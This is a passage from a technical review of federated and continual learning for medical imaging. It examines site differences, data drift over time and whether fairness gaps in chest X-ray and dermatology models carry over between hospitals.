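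Differences in annotation could explain the pattern at site A. Suppose that site A's experts outline a lesion as 100 voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D scan), while site B's experts also include its blurred rim and mark 140. A model that had learned site B's style perfectly would mark all 100 of site A's lesion voxels, plus 40 that site A counts as background. At site A, its precision would be 71% and its Dice score $200/240 \approx 0.83$, despite perfect sensitivity. Site B supplied 65% of the training cases, so the shared model would have followed site B's style more closely. This explanation fits the combination of higher sensitivity and lower precision, but it remains a guess because the study does not measure how the sites' outlines differ.

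Scanner variety doesn't explain the ranking of the sites. Site A used scanners from three manufacturers and had the highest score, while B and C both used Siemens Skyra machines and did worse. Site C's patients had less lesion tissue, which tends to lower Dice. If a model misses 20 voxels and wrongly adds 20, it scores 0.80 on a 100-voxel lesion but 0.60 on a 50-voxel one. Site C also had only ten test cases, so its true average could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.77.

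### When more local training helps

Hindawi and colleagues found that performance dropped abruptly when each site trained for more than one epoch (one stage of local training) per round, as would be expected from client drift. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025, *Navigating real-world challenges*) found the opposite in a digital pathology federation. Their three clients, at Roche in California and at two institutions in Zurich, held microscope images of metastatic melanoma and trained one model to outline tumour tissue and another to find immune cells. The table gives the F1 score for outlines, which uses the same formula as Dice.

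| Local epochs per round | Dermatology (13 test cases) | Retrospective (20) | Tumor Profiler (80) | Mean | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 4 days |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 10 days |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 25 days |

More local training raised the score at all three clients. For immune cells, the mean score rose from 0.67 with one epoch to 0.71 with five, and training for 20 epochs did not raise it further.

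These results contradict the simple rule that more local training is worse, but they are compatible with the mathematics of drift. In the earlier toy model, taking more local steps brings the model to its resting point in fewer rounds, but that point is further from the shared optimum. The pathology runs may have ended before reaching their resting points. Training stopped after 20 rounds without improvement, which amounts to 20 passes over the data with one local epoch per round and 400 passes with 20 local epochs. The longest run also took six times as long as the shortest. The experiment therefore varies the amount of training as well as the interval between averaging. To isolate drift, Schoenpflug and colleagues would have to give every setting the same total number of passes and continue until the scores levelled off.

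Repeating the longest run five times in sequence would take about four months. This is a general weakness of working federations. Researchers can easily average results over random seeds in a simulation, but in a real network each run occupies several institutions' computers, and the slowest one limits its speed.

The federated model gave the best results across the three test sets combined, but a model trained only on the dermatology clinic's nine cases beat it by 0.11 on that clinic's test cases. The other two local models scored below 0.35 there, so the clinic's images were clearly unusual. Randomly varying the stain colours during training raised those two local models' mean scores across all the test sets by 0.13 and 0.17, but raised the federated model's by only 0.02. A hospital that trains alone can therefore get part of the benefit of varied partners by varying the stain colours in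 its own images.

The network crossed the Atlantic, but the patients may have been more alike than that suggests. The California client held images from a Swiss trial, and all three cohorts had ethical approval in Zurich. A study can have a working network between distant sites without having a varied set of patients.

### Pancreatic cancer: near chance in Berlin

Before an operation for pancreatic cancer, surgeons want to know whether the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. Radiologists find only 14–44% of such cases on CT. In *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the spread with a model pretrained on 148,000 CT scans, using data from 546 patients at hospitals in Berlin, Göttingen and Bonn. The paper describes the hospitals exchanging model parameters but gives no details of a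 computer network linking them, so the federation may have been simulated. Denissen and colleagues complain that published methods often don't make clear whether a federation was real or simulated.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the same as LTR accuracy with two diagnoses, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Training | Berlin | Göttingen | Bonn | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | not given |
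| FedAvg | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| FedDisco | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| FedBN | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| FedALA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| New method | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Pooled | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In Berlin, no federated method did better than guessing, and even pooled training did only slightly better. FedBN, which keeps normalisation local, classified almost every patient as negative, while FedALA, which adapts the averaging to each hospital, classified almost every patient as positive.

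The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its published rates imply test sets of only 32 patients in Berlin, 40 in Göttingen and 36 in Bonn. Berlin had ten patients without metastases, so one changed prediction among them moves its balanced accuracy by 0.05. An approximate 95% interval for the new method's balanced accuracy is 0.26 to 0.58 in Berlin and 0.56 to 0.86 in Göttingen. For all three hospitals together it is 0.49 to 0.69, which includes 0.5, the level expected by chance. The new method may be better than FedAvg, but the study is too small to establish this.

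There is also reason to doubt the explanation for the new method's lead. It gives hospital $k$ a weight proportional to

$$n_k - a\,d_k - \gamma\,\Delta_k + b,$$

with negative values set to zero. Here $n_k$ is the number of training patients, $d_k$ measures how unbalanced the hospital's diagnoses are, and $\Delta_k$ measures how far its final layer points away from the shared model's. The chosen settings were $a=b=0.1$ and $\gamma=10$. Each hospital had more than 110 training patients, so a $\Delta_k$ of 0.1 would reduce its weight by less than 1%, and the method would be almost identical to FedAvg. The formula makes a real difference only if the software uses each hospital's share of the patients instead of the number.

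Some of the failures come from the threshold. FedALA classified every Berlin patient as positive, yet it ranked them better than any other federated method did, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.82, compared with about 0.69 for random ranking. A different threshold might have made the model useful in Berlin, but its ranking in Göttingen was no better than random.

### Federated against pooled training

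Researchers often treat pooled training as the best result that federated training could hope for. In several of these studies, though, federated training did better:

| Task | Measure | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from brain MRI | Mean error in years (lower is better) | 6.08 | 7.02 |
| Spinal angle, a large hospital | Mean error in degrees (lower is better) | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Tissue outlines, three German centres | Dice | 0.754 | 0.719 |
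| Melanoma outlines, one cohort split at random | F1 | 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Immune cells, same cohort | Mean average precision | 0.704 | 0.675 |
| Pancreatic cancer, FedAvg | Balanced accuracy | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Denissen and colleagues obtained the brain-age result. They first placed three public datasets in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague, then trained on their own patients. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* reported the German result. It linked centres in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig behind their hospital firewalls, and its federated model also outperformed all three local models.

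Splitting up data adds no information about patients, so something else must explain why these federated models outperformed pooled ones. The German study suggests that averaging models from different sites keeps any one of them from fitting its own images too closely, but its cohort is small. Differences in training time or settings, or chance, could also explain the gains. A pooled model is a fair upper limit only if researchers tune it as carefully as the federated one. The melanoma experiment best isolates the effect of federation itself, because it split one cohort at random and the clients' data did not differ systematically. The differences in performance were small and went in opposite directions for the two tasks.

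### Scanners, patients and labels arrive together

Data from real sites contain differences that simulations seldom include, such as wider outlines drawn by one hospital's experts, X-rays labelled by software at one hospital and by radiologists at another, or errors in a tenth of the reference outlines. MedFL-Stress and FedMedICL were not designed to include these differences. Working networks also have technical failures. At five of the 32 institutions in the brain-tumour challenge, technical problems prevented some of the models from running, and in the multiple sclerosis network an outage at any site could halt a round for every site.

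Hospitals can differ in their scanners, patients and labelling practices all at once. A federation of three hospitals gives only two independent differences in score, which is too few to separate at least three possible causes. Many combinations of scanner, patient and labelling effects would fit the scores exactly. Testing more patients at each hospital would make the scores more precise but would not reduce the number of possible explanations.

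Including more hospitals would help separate the effects of scanners and labelling methods if some shared a scanner but labelled differently, and others shared a labelling method but used different scanners. The 32 institutions in the challenge might have allowed such comparisons, but the organisers had too little information about the scans and patients to make them, partly because hospitals often withhold these details for privacy reasons.

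Targeted experiments could separate some of the causes with far fewer sites. If the same radiologists relabelled a sample of images from every hospital and the gaps between hospitals shrank, differences in labelling would explain part of those gaps. Scanning the same volunteers at each hospital would isolate the effect of the machines, because the patients and their diseases would stay the same. The relabelling experiment would be fairly easy to run for CheXpert's drop in performance on pneumonia, because the X-rays are already public. The radiologists who labelled the Vietnamese collection could read a few hundred of them to test whether the federated model had become worse at recognising pneumonia or had learned a different definition of it.

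## Evidence on change over time

A hospital's data may change over time because its machines, patients or labels change. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, distinguishes changes in image acquisition, patient demographics and clinical practice, such as an updated definition of a disease. Researchers need different records to detect each kind of change, and a model should respond to each differently.

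| What changes | Example | Records that can reveal it | Does the old knowledge still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners, software or protocols | A clinic updates its ultrasound software | Device and software version for each image; ideally, the same patients imaged both ways | Only while old machines or old images remain in use |
| Patients and disease rates | COVID-19 arrives | Dates, ages and confirmed diagnoses | Yes, because the older diseases still occur |
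| Labels or reporting rules | Radiologists adopt a new definition of pneumonia | Old images that the same readers label again under the new rule | Not where the new rule replaces the old one |

The last column matters because the usual measure of forgetting counts every drop in performance on old test data as a loss. But if a hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia, it wants the model to stop giving the old answers.

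Few public datasets allow comparisons over time, because hospitals commonly remove dates before releasing patient data. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) could date the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR only to within three years. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account when testing models.

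### The same patients, before and after an update

The cleanest way to study an equipment change is to examine the same patients with both versions. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, trained models to recognise malignant breast lumps from data that included the patient's age and ultrasound measurements of the lump's stiffness. All the training measurements came from the original software. They then tested the models on 385 other patients, each measured with both the original and the updated software.

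The update raised the average measured speed of a wave crossing the tissue from about 3 to 5 metres per second. Two models improved, with AUCs rising from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934. A third model's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847, although this change was only just statistically significant. Differences between patients can't explain these results, so the same update can improve one model and worsen another.

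Some models perform well on old samples. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested a cancer-grading model on biopsies from 1998 to 2015. Its agreement with the reference grades, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.83 for the oldest samples and 0.87 for the newest. But the researchers balanced the cancer grades across periods, which removed any change in severity. They also grouped the samples by biopsy date rather than scan date, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of changes in slide scanners.

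### What the pandemic changed

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults. The X-rays came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and were taken between January 2016 and December 2020. The team tracked the AUC of a 14-label classifier and separately looked for drift, a change over time in the data themselves.

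The drift detector compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one, leaving 30 days between the periods. One network compressed each image into 512 numbers, and the detector combined these with the classifier's 14 outputs. A statistical test then estimated how often two samples from the same distribution would differ this much by chance. The detector needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could run it as soon as there are enough images.

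The pandemic changed the model's inputs, and the detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave with some delay. The model's average AUC stayed fairly stable throughout.

This doesn't mean that the model coped well with COVID-19, because the disease wasn't one of its 14 labels and the AUC couldn't measure whether the model recognised it. The average could also hide a failure on one of the labelled diagnoses, since a fall of 0.14 in the AUC for one label would lower the average by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the hospital that the X-rays came from, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual diagnoses were more sensitive.

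The labels may have drifted as well. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy could change if radiologists described their findings differently during the pandemic. The detector also could not identify why the images changed. COVID-19 brought new patterns of lung damage, but people with other illnesses also stayed away from hospital.

### How many images a detector needs

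COVID-19 was a large change, and 500 images per period were enough to detect it. To test smaller changes, Kore and colleagues replaced part of the later sample with patients from a single group, such as men. With 500 images in each sample, the detector found no significant change even when the added men made up half the later sample. With 4,000 images, it found a significant change once the added men made up 40%. If half the original patients were men, this would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%.

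The detector was much more sensitive to some groups than to others. With 4,000 images, it detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced by patients aged 18 to 35, which would raise their share from about 6% to 11%. For patients aged 65 or over, it detected the change only when 30% of the sample was replaced, which would raise their share from about 62% to 73%.

Trillium's dataset contains about 4,000 X-rays per month, so the hospital system could run a test of this size monthly. A hospital with a tenth as many would need ten months to collect enough for one test, and the change might be over by then.

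### Why an alarm doesn't prove harm

A detector can also react to changes that make no difference to the diagnosis. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two chest X-ray networks. The last layer of each network computes its outputs from 1,024 internal features $h$:

$$z = Wh + b.$$

If a change $\delta$ in the features $h$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then $W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$, so the outputs stay the same. With five diagnoses, such changes span 1,019 of the 1,024 feature dimensions. When the team made such changes in six tests, a detector monitoring the features raised an alarm every time, while one monitoring the five diagnostic outputs never did.

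The team also altered the X-rays themselves, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output detector in 52%. Monitoring the outputs avoids some irrelevant alarms, but it can miss changes that matter for a small group of patients. Neither network reached the team's minimum AUC of 0.75, so these alarm rates may not apply to better models.

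Monitoring accuracy directly can also raise false alarms. Tzanis and Klontzas (2025) built *ReclAIm*, a system of AI agents that retrains a model when any of its scores falls by more than 5%. It flagged 8 of 18 models, but six of those were tested on datasets the researchers had split at random, so time could not explain the drop. One of these six recognised 92% of the images in one class on the first test set and only 18% on the second. An unstable model or an unlucky split is a more likely explanation than drift.

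### Imaging models in use

In a British trial, Google's mammography system kept its AUC but flagged too many women to be practical at its original threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the team set this threshold using data from 2016, then ran the system at 12 London sites in 2023–24 without letting it affect patients' care. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data, but the system initially flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the threshold, the system flagged 6.7% and 10%.

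Newer machines probably contributed. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on an older model. Readers had also become more selective, and the mix of cases had changed. The live test lasted only about two months, so it can't show when in the intervening years the threshold stopped working well.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes longer monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, where 17 imaging algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week. During 2024, one that outlines arteries in the head and neck increasingly failed to produce any output. Its running average failure rate stayed below 5%, and each error report looked like a separate problem. At the annual review, the team traced many of the failures to new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce larger images and thinner slices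 than the algorithm could process. When the algorithm failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries, compared with 19 minutes when they only had to correct its outline.

Another Mayo algorithm stopped running because the description of an MRI scan had changed, so the hospital's software no longer sent it images. The team noticed because the weekly run count had dropped to zero. Accuracy scores would not have revealed the failure, because there were no outputs to score.

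In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in different clinical areas of one large healthcare organisation. The systems' calibration drifted consistently after deployment, which fits the British finding that a threshold can go out of date while the AUC stays the same.

### Why drift is harder to see in a federation

Hospitals replace scanners and face epidemics at different times, so no single date separates "before" from "after" for a whole federation. If training continues, a change at one hospital also reaches the others through the shared model, and their scores can fall even though their own machines, patients and labels have stayed the same. However, the different timing also allows comparisons between hospitals. If only one hospital has a new scanner and only its scores fall, a fault in the shared model is a less likely cause.

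Averages can hide opposite changes even within one screening programme. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* found a false-positive rate of 52.6 per 1,000 screens both before and after the change, but the rate rose from 94.6 to 120 per 1,000 at women's first screens and fell from 45.6 to 41.8 at later ones. These results come from human readers, but an AI system's average could hide a similar pattern.

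The table gives an invented example with five hospitals. Between January and March, hospital A updates its software, which helps the shared model, and hospital E installs a scanner that makes the model perform worse.

| Hospital | Ill patients per month | Found in January | Found in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| E | 20 | 18 | 12 |
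| All five | 420 | 378 (90.0%) | 377 (89.8%) |

The overall share of ill patients the model finds barely changes, but at hospital E it falls from 90% to 60%. Hospital E could notice this drop in its own figures if it had confirmed diagnoses for all 20 patients. A drop to 80% would be much harder to distinguish from chance, because a model that still found 90% of ill patients on average would find 16 or fewer out of 20 in about 13% of months. Testing every hospital each month with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce about three false alarms a year across the federation.

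Confirmed diagnoses can take years. The British mammography study needed 39 months of follow-up to count cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next one. Its live test included 9,266 women but only 73 cancers found at screening, split between two services. Some scans may never get a label if AI reports them without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI classifies as normal.

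Hospitals can share monitoring results without sharing images. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, using old chest X-rays and two commercial AI tools at two British hospital trusts. Over ten reading sessions in three months, readers' agreement with the AI stayed roughly level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71% to 83%, as estimated from the fitted model.

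The rise could reflect justified trust or excessive reliance on the AI, and the study had no independent diagnoses to show which. If readers rely on the AI too much and their reports later serve as labels, the AI will appear more accurate than it is. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late, so the study has results on changes in the images and AI outputs for only one trust. Some authors work for the company that makes the platform.

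### DP-FedEPC: time as a growing list of labels

Sinhal and colleagues studied a different part of the problem, how to keep training a model without forgetting. They tested a method called DP-FedEPC on four simulated CheXpert hospitals. The paper's abstract reports AUC gains of 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points and over 40% less forgetting than FedAvg and simple sequential training. The detailed results vary more widely, depending on the comparison. In the scores given earlier, the version with moderate privacy noise was 5.5 points above FedAvg on recent images, but 0.9 points below FedAvg with access to all past images. Compared with hospitals that trained alone and used the same kinds of protection against forgetting, DP-FedEPC gained 2.8 points and reduced forgetting from 4.9 to 2.2 points.

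The 2.8-point gain over training alone is the most relevant result for a hospital deciding whether to join a federation. The 5.5-point gain comes mostly from preventing forgetting, which a hospital could also do on its own.

One of the protections is elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks by $\lambda\sum_i F_i(w_i-w_i^*)^2$. Each hospital estimates a parameter's importance $F_i$ by calculating, for each image in a sample, how strongly a small change in the parameter would affect the log-probability of the correct labels, then averaging the squares of these values.

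Suppose the new task alone has the loss $(w-1)^2$, and a parameter's old value is 0. With the penalty, the best value becomes

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}.$$

The parameter moves only to 0.10 if $\lambda F = 9$, but to 0.91 if $\lambda F = 0.1$. The network can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing parameters that the old tasks hardly used.

In the federated version, the server averages the importance values, weighting each hospital by its number of images. The smallest simulated hospital has 10% of the patients, so a parameter that matters only there has about a tenth of its local importance in the average. This could leave what the model learned from a small hospital poorly protected, but performance on recent images was better than with FedAvg at all four hospitals. The smallest gained 4.0 points, and the one with more intensive-care patients gained the most, 5.9 points.

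Sinhal and colleagues simulate change over time within CheXpert by adding new findings in stages, at all four hospitals at once. They don't describe sorting the X-rays by date, and they don't simulate a scanner replacement or a change in how radiologists define an existing finding.

Domini and colleagues distinguish class-incremental learning, in which the list of possible answers grows, from domain-incremental learning, in which the inputs change but the list doesn't. DP-FedEPC's tasks resemble class-incremental learning, while FedMedICL's splits by age and skin type are domain-incremental, so good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other. Elastic weight consolidation also relies on the old answers still being correct. If hospitals changed their definition of pneumonia, its penalty would hold the model closer to the outdated definition.

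### Can simulated tasks replace dated records?

Simulated tasks reasonably test which method forgets less under a known change, and researchers can score every prediction immediately. But researchers can't use these tasks to learn how often such changes occur in hospitals, or whether anyone would notice them in time.

Real changes rarely happen as a switch from one task to the next. The first COVID-19 wave came and went at Trillium, and the Mayo Clinic used its new CT scanners alongside older ones. FedMedICL's simulated epidemic is more realistic than DP-FedEPC's setup in one respect, because COVID-19 spreads at different speeds at different hospitals in the simulation, but the schedule is still invented.

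Some researchers simulate drift by switching datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* replaces adult chest X-rays with children's, or images from one public collection with images from another. It assumes that 100 images arrive each day for two months. Such abrupt changes are probably easier to detect than a gradual change at one hospital. Switching collections can also change the patients, machines and labels at once.

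Zhou and colleagues offer a better way to evaluate models on dated records. They choose a past date, train a model only on data up to then, and test it on each later period. They repeat this for successive dates, training on either the full history or only the four most recent periods. To separate the effect of using recent data from that of using more data, they also train on an equally large random sample of the full history. Across several medical datasets, the usual random splits overestimated how well models would do on later patients. However, only one of their six data sources contains images.

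A federated version would limit each hospital's training to the images and labels it had by a given date, then report later results for each hospital separately. Trillium's records could support a small trial because they include the date and hospital of each X-ray, although its sites belong to one system and serve the same city. Researchers would also need device records and a sample of relabelled images to separate the three kinds of change.

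Even good dated records cover only one pandemic and one order of events, so they can't show what would have happened if the scanners had changed first. Simulations can test this, and dated records could make them more realistic by supplying the timing, such as how quickly each hospital replaced its scanners and how long its diagnoses took to arrive.

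## Does fairness at one hospital carry over to another?

Patients also differ between hospitals, so the groups for which a model makes the most errors may change when it is used at another hospital. Researchers have studied this mostly with models trained on one hospital's images or on pooled data.

Imaging models encode patients' age, sex and race even when they aren't trained to recognise these attributes. *Drop the shortcuts* cites work by Gichoya and colleagues, whose network identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and written reports without diagnostic labels. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal features recognised women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black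 patients with 0.78. Three radiologists who judged the same 480 X-rays did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race.

A network can encode a demographic attribute without using it for diagnosis. If the network does use it, and the link between the attribute and the disease has no clinical basis, the attribute is a demographic shortcut.

Most audits look for underdiagnosis, where a model classifies an ill patient as healthy. For a disease label such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), this is a false negative. Many chest X-ray collections also have a "no finding" label, where a positive means the patient looks healthy, so underdiagnosis is a false positive for that label. If a model misses 30 of 100 ill young patients and 10 of 100 ill old ones, the underdiagnosis gap is 20 percentage points.

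### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on five other collections: CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), PadChest, VinDr-CXR and SIIM, which was made for finding pneumothorax. They trained one network for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six algorithms, 12 settings per algorithm and three random seeds. The tasks were to recognise "no finding", fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex combined with race.

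One of the six algorithms was ordinary training, and another averaged the network's parameters over time. The other four try to make the model fairer:

- ReSample balances patient groups in training, like group balancing in FedMedICL.
- GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss.
- DANN trains the network against a second one that tries to guess the patient's group from its features, which pushes the network to hide that information.
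- CDANN does the same separately for patients with and without the disease.

With ordinary training, underdiagnosis gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For enlarged hearts, false negative rates differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap at the Boston hospital where the models were trained, with about the same AUC.

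The team asked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, with gaps measured by age, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with gaps measured by sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations, three had positive correlations below 0.5 and eight had correlations of 0.5 or higher. Fairness in Boston was therefore a useful guide to fairness elsewhere in about half the combinations. Overall AUC carried over well in all 16.

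These correlations are harder to interpret because the main external test merged the five collections. Based on the published age shares, NIH supplies about 39% of the merged X-rays of patients aged 18 to 40 but only about 1% of those of patients over 80. A gap between young and old patients in the merged data can therefore partly reflect a difference between hospitals.

### Which group got worse?

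To locate the source of a new gap, Yang and colleagues split it into the old gap and the change in each group's error rate. With $G$ for women's error rate minus men's, and $\Delta$ for the change in a group's rate after the move,

$$G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{old}} + \Delta_{\text{women}} - \Delta_{\text{men}}.$$

One example is a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert and moved to MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the gap in its false positive rate (women minus men) was −0.1 percentage points. After the move, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

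The published parts add up to 3.0 rather than 3.2, and the 2023 preprint has the same figures. Rounding could only just explain the 0.2 difference. The parts would add up to exactly 3.2 if the original −0.1 were the men's rate minus the women's.

The formula is true by definition, so it shows which group got worse but not why. Part of the rise may come from the threshold. The team chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the F1 score, which depends on how common a label is. "No finding" applies to 10.0% of the CheXpert images and 39.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images. If the team chose a new threshold on MIMIC-CXR, that threshold would probably classify more patients as healthy, including more who are ill. This would appear in the decomposition as an effect of the new hospital, even though a hospital could undo it by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

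### Why encoding less can help

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of making this choice using only the training hospital's data, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Models chosen because their features contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller fairness gaps on the external datasets, on average, than models chosen for their small gap at the training hospital. Among the algorithms, DANN had the smallest average gap on the external datasets.

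The reported p-value for the first comparison is below $10^{-93}$, which overstates the evidence. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a p-value much below $10^{-24}$, so the team almost certainly ran the test on the 1,000 random resamples of those results. More resamples would lower the p-value without adding any patients or hospitals.

The finding still has a plausible explanation. At hospital A, the disease from the earlier example affects 2% of patients under 60 and 12% of older ones. If an X-ray shows a shadow that is ten times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, then by Bayes' rule an older patient has a 58% probability of being ill and a younger one 17%. A model that can recognise age will learn these two scores, and at a threshold of 50% it will flag only the older patient. At hospital B the disease affects 12% of patients of every age, so both patients should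 score 58%, but the model still gives the younger one 17%.

This model would also miss more young patients at A, and the gap there should have been a warning. But a small gap at A doesn't prove that a model doesn't use age. The gap can be small by chance, or because two effects cancel, such as disease that is harder to see in older lungs and a score that rises when the patient looks old. If B's scanner changes only one of these effects, the gap grows. How strongly a model encodes age may predict this risk better than the gap at A does.

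Removing demographic information can make a model less accurate. In the same example, the scores of 58% and 17% are correct at A, so a model that couldn't recognise age would be less accurate there. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if the training and test data have the same distribution, removing information that the model would otherwise use always reduces its performance. Removal can help only if the training data contain a link between group and diagnosis that won't hold where the model is used.

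Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, go further and argue that complete removal can itself create bias. If a model's features have the same distribution in both groups, it flags the same share of each. When the true disease rates are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the groups' error rates must then satisfy

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

At hospital A, the two error rates would add up to at least 10 percentage points no matter how good the images were, and all of that error could fall on one group.

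Parikh and colleagues prefer removing group information separately among ill and healthy patients, as CDANN tries to do. Features matched across groups in this way still match if disease rates change, as long as the images of ill and healthy patients in each group stay the same. Yet DANN, which ignores the diagnosis, had the smallest average gap outside Boston. Incomplete removal may explain this. In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, a classifier could still recognise sex with an AUC of at least 0.60 after the strongest method was applied. They suggest that earlier methods succeeded by making networks rely less on demographic information rather than by eliminating it, and they recommend keeping only as much of it as is needed for accurate diagnosis.

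Evidence from newer models is consistent with this. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could recover from the features of X-ray foundation models, and underdiagnosis gaps between age groups narrowed. They measured this on patients from the same collection, so it does not test transfer to another hospital.

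### When fairness can transfer

Whether a fairness gap stays the same at another hospital depends on which part of the data changes. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff and colleagues at Google, 2022) sets out the conditions using causal graphs, which show which variables influence which others. For error rates, only $P(x \mid y, a)$ matters, the distribution of images $x$ given disease status $y$ and demographic group $a$. For example, the share of ill women that a fixed model misses depends only on what ill women's images look like. If two hospitals differ in their mix of patients or in each group's disease rate, but $P(x \mid y, a)$ is the same, every group keeps its false negative and false positive rates, so the gaps carry over exactly. A new scanner, or a hospital where one group arrives with more advanced disease,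 breaks this condition.

The gap between groups in the share of patients flagged carries over if each group's images have the same distribution, $P(x \mid a)$, at both hospitals. A change in disease rates within groups usually changes that distribution, even when it leaves the false negative rates unchanged. Because different measures carry over under different conditions, a claim that fairness transfers is incomplete unless it names the measure.

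Schrouff and colleagues applied this to a model that recognises skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service with 17 sites in two American states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on the American patients and 12.86 on the Colombian ones.

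They then tested each factor in turn:

| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients, $P(a)$ | Median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian data; the sexes were well matched |
| Diagnoses, $P(y \mid a)$ | Three of 27 categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex |
| Images, $P(x \mid y, a)$ | Images differed even among patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex |

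One visible difference was the number of photographs per case. For a common benign growth in women over 65, the median was three in the American data and five in the Colombian data, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases. All three factors changed, so none of the conditions for transfer held. The American audit wasn't wrong, but no one could have used it to predict the gap in Colombia.

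Correcting a model for fairness at one site can make it less fair at another. In Schrouff and colleagues' other case, a model used medical records to predict which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Adjusting its predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in general units cut the accuracy gap between those groups there from 7 points to 0.8. In specialist cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the error-rate gap from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap reached 11.4 points.

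### A bad model or a bad threshold?

The audits so far measure error rates at a threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) asked whether differences in these rates between groups mean that a model ranks some groups' images less well, or only that a shared threshold suits those groups less well. They trained simple classifiers on the features of 13 public image networks, most of them foundation models. Of the 133 resulting models, 117 classify chest X-rays.

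| Chest X-ray models with a significant race gap | In AUC | In false positive rate | Median gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
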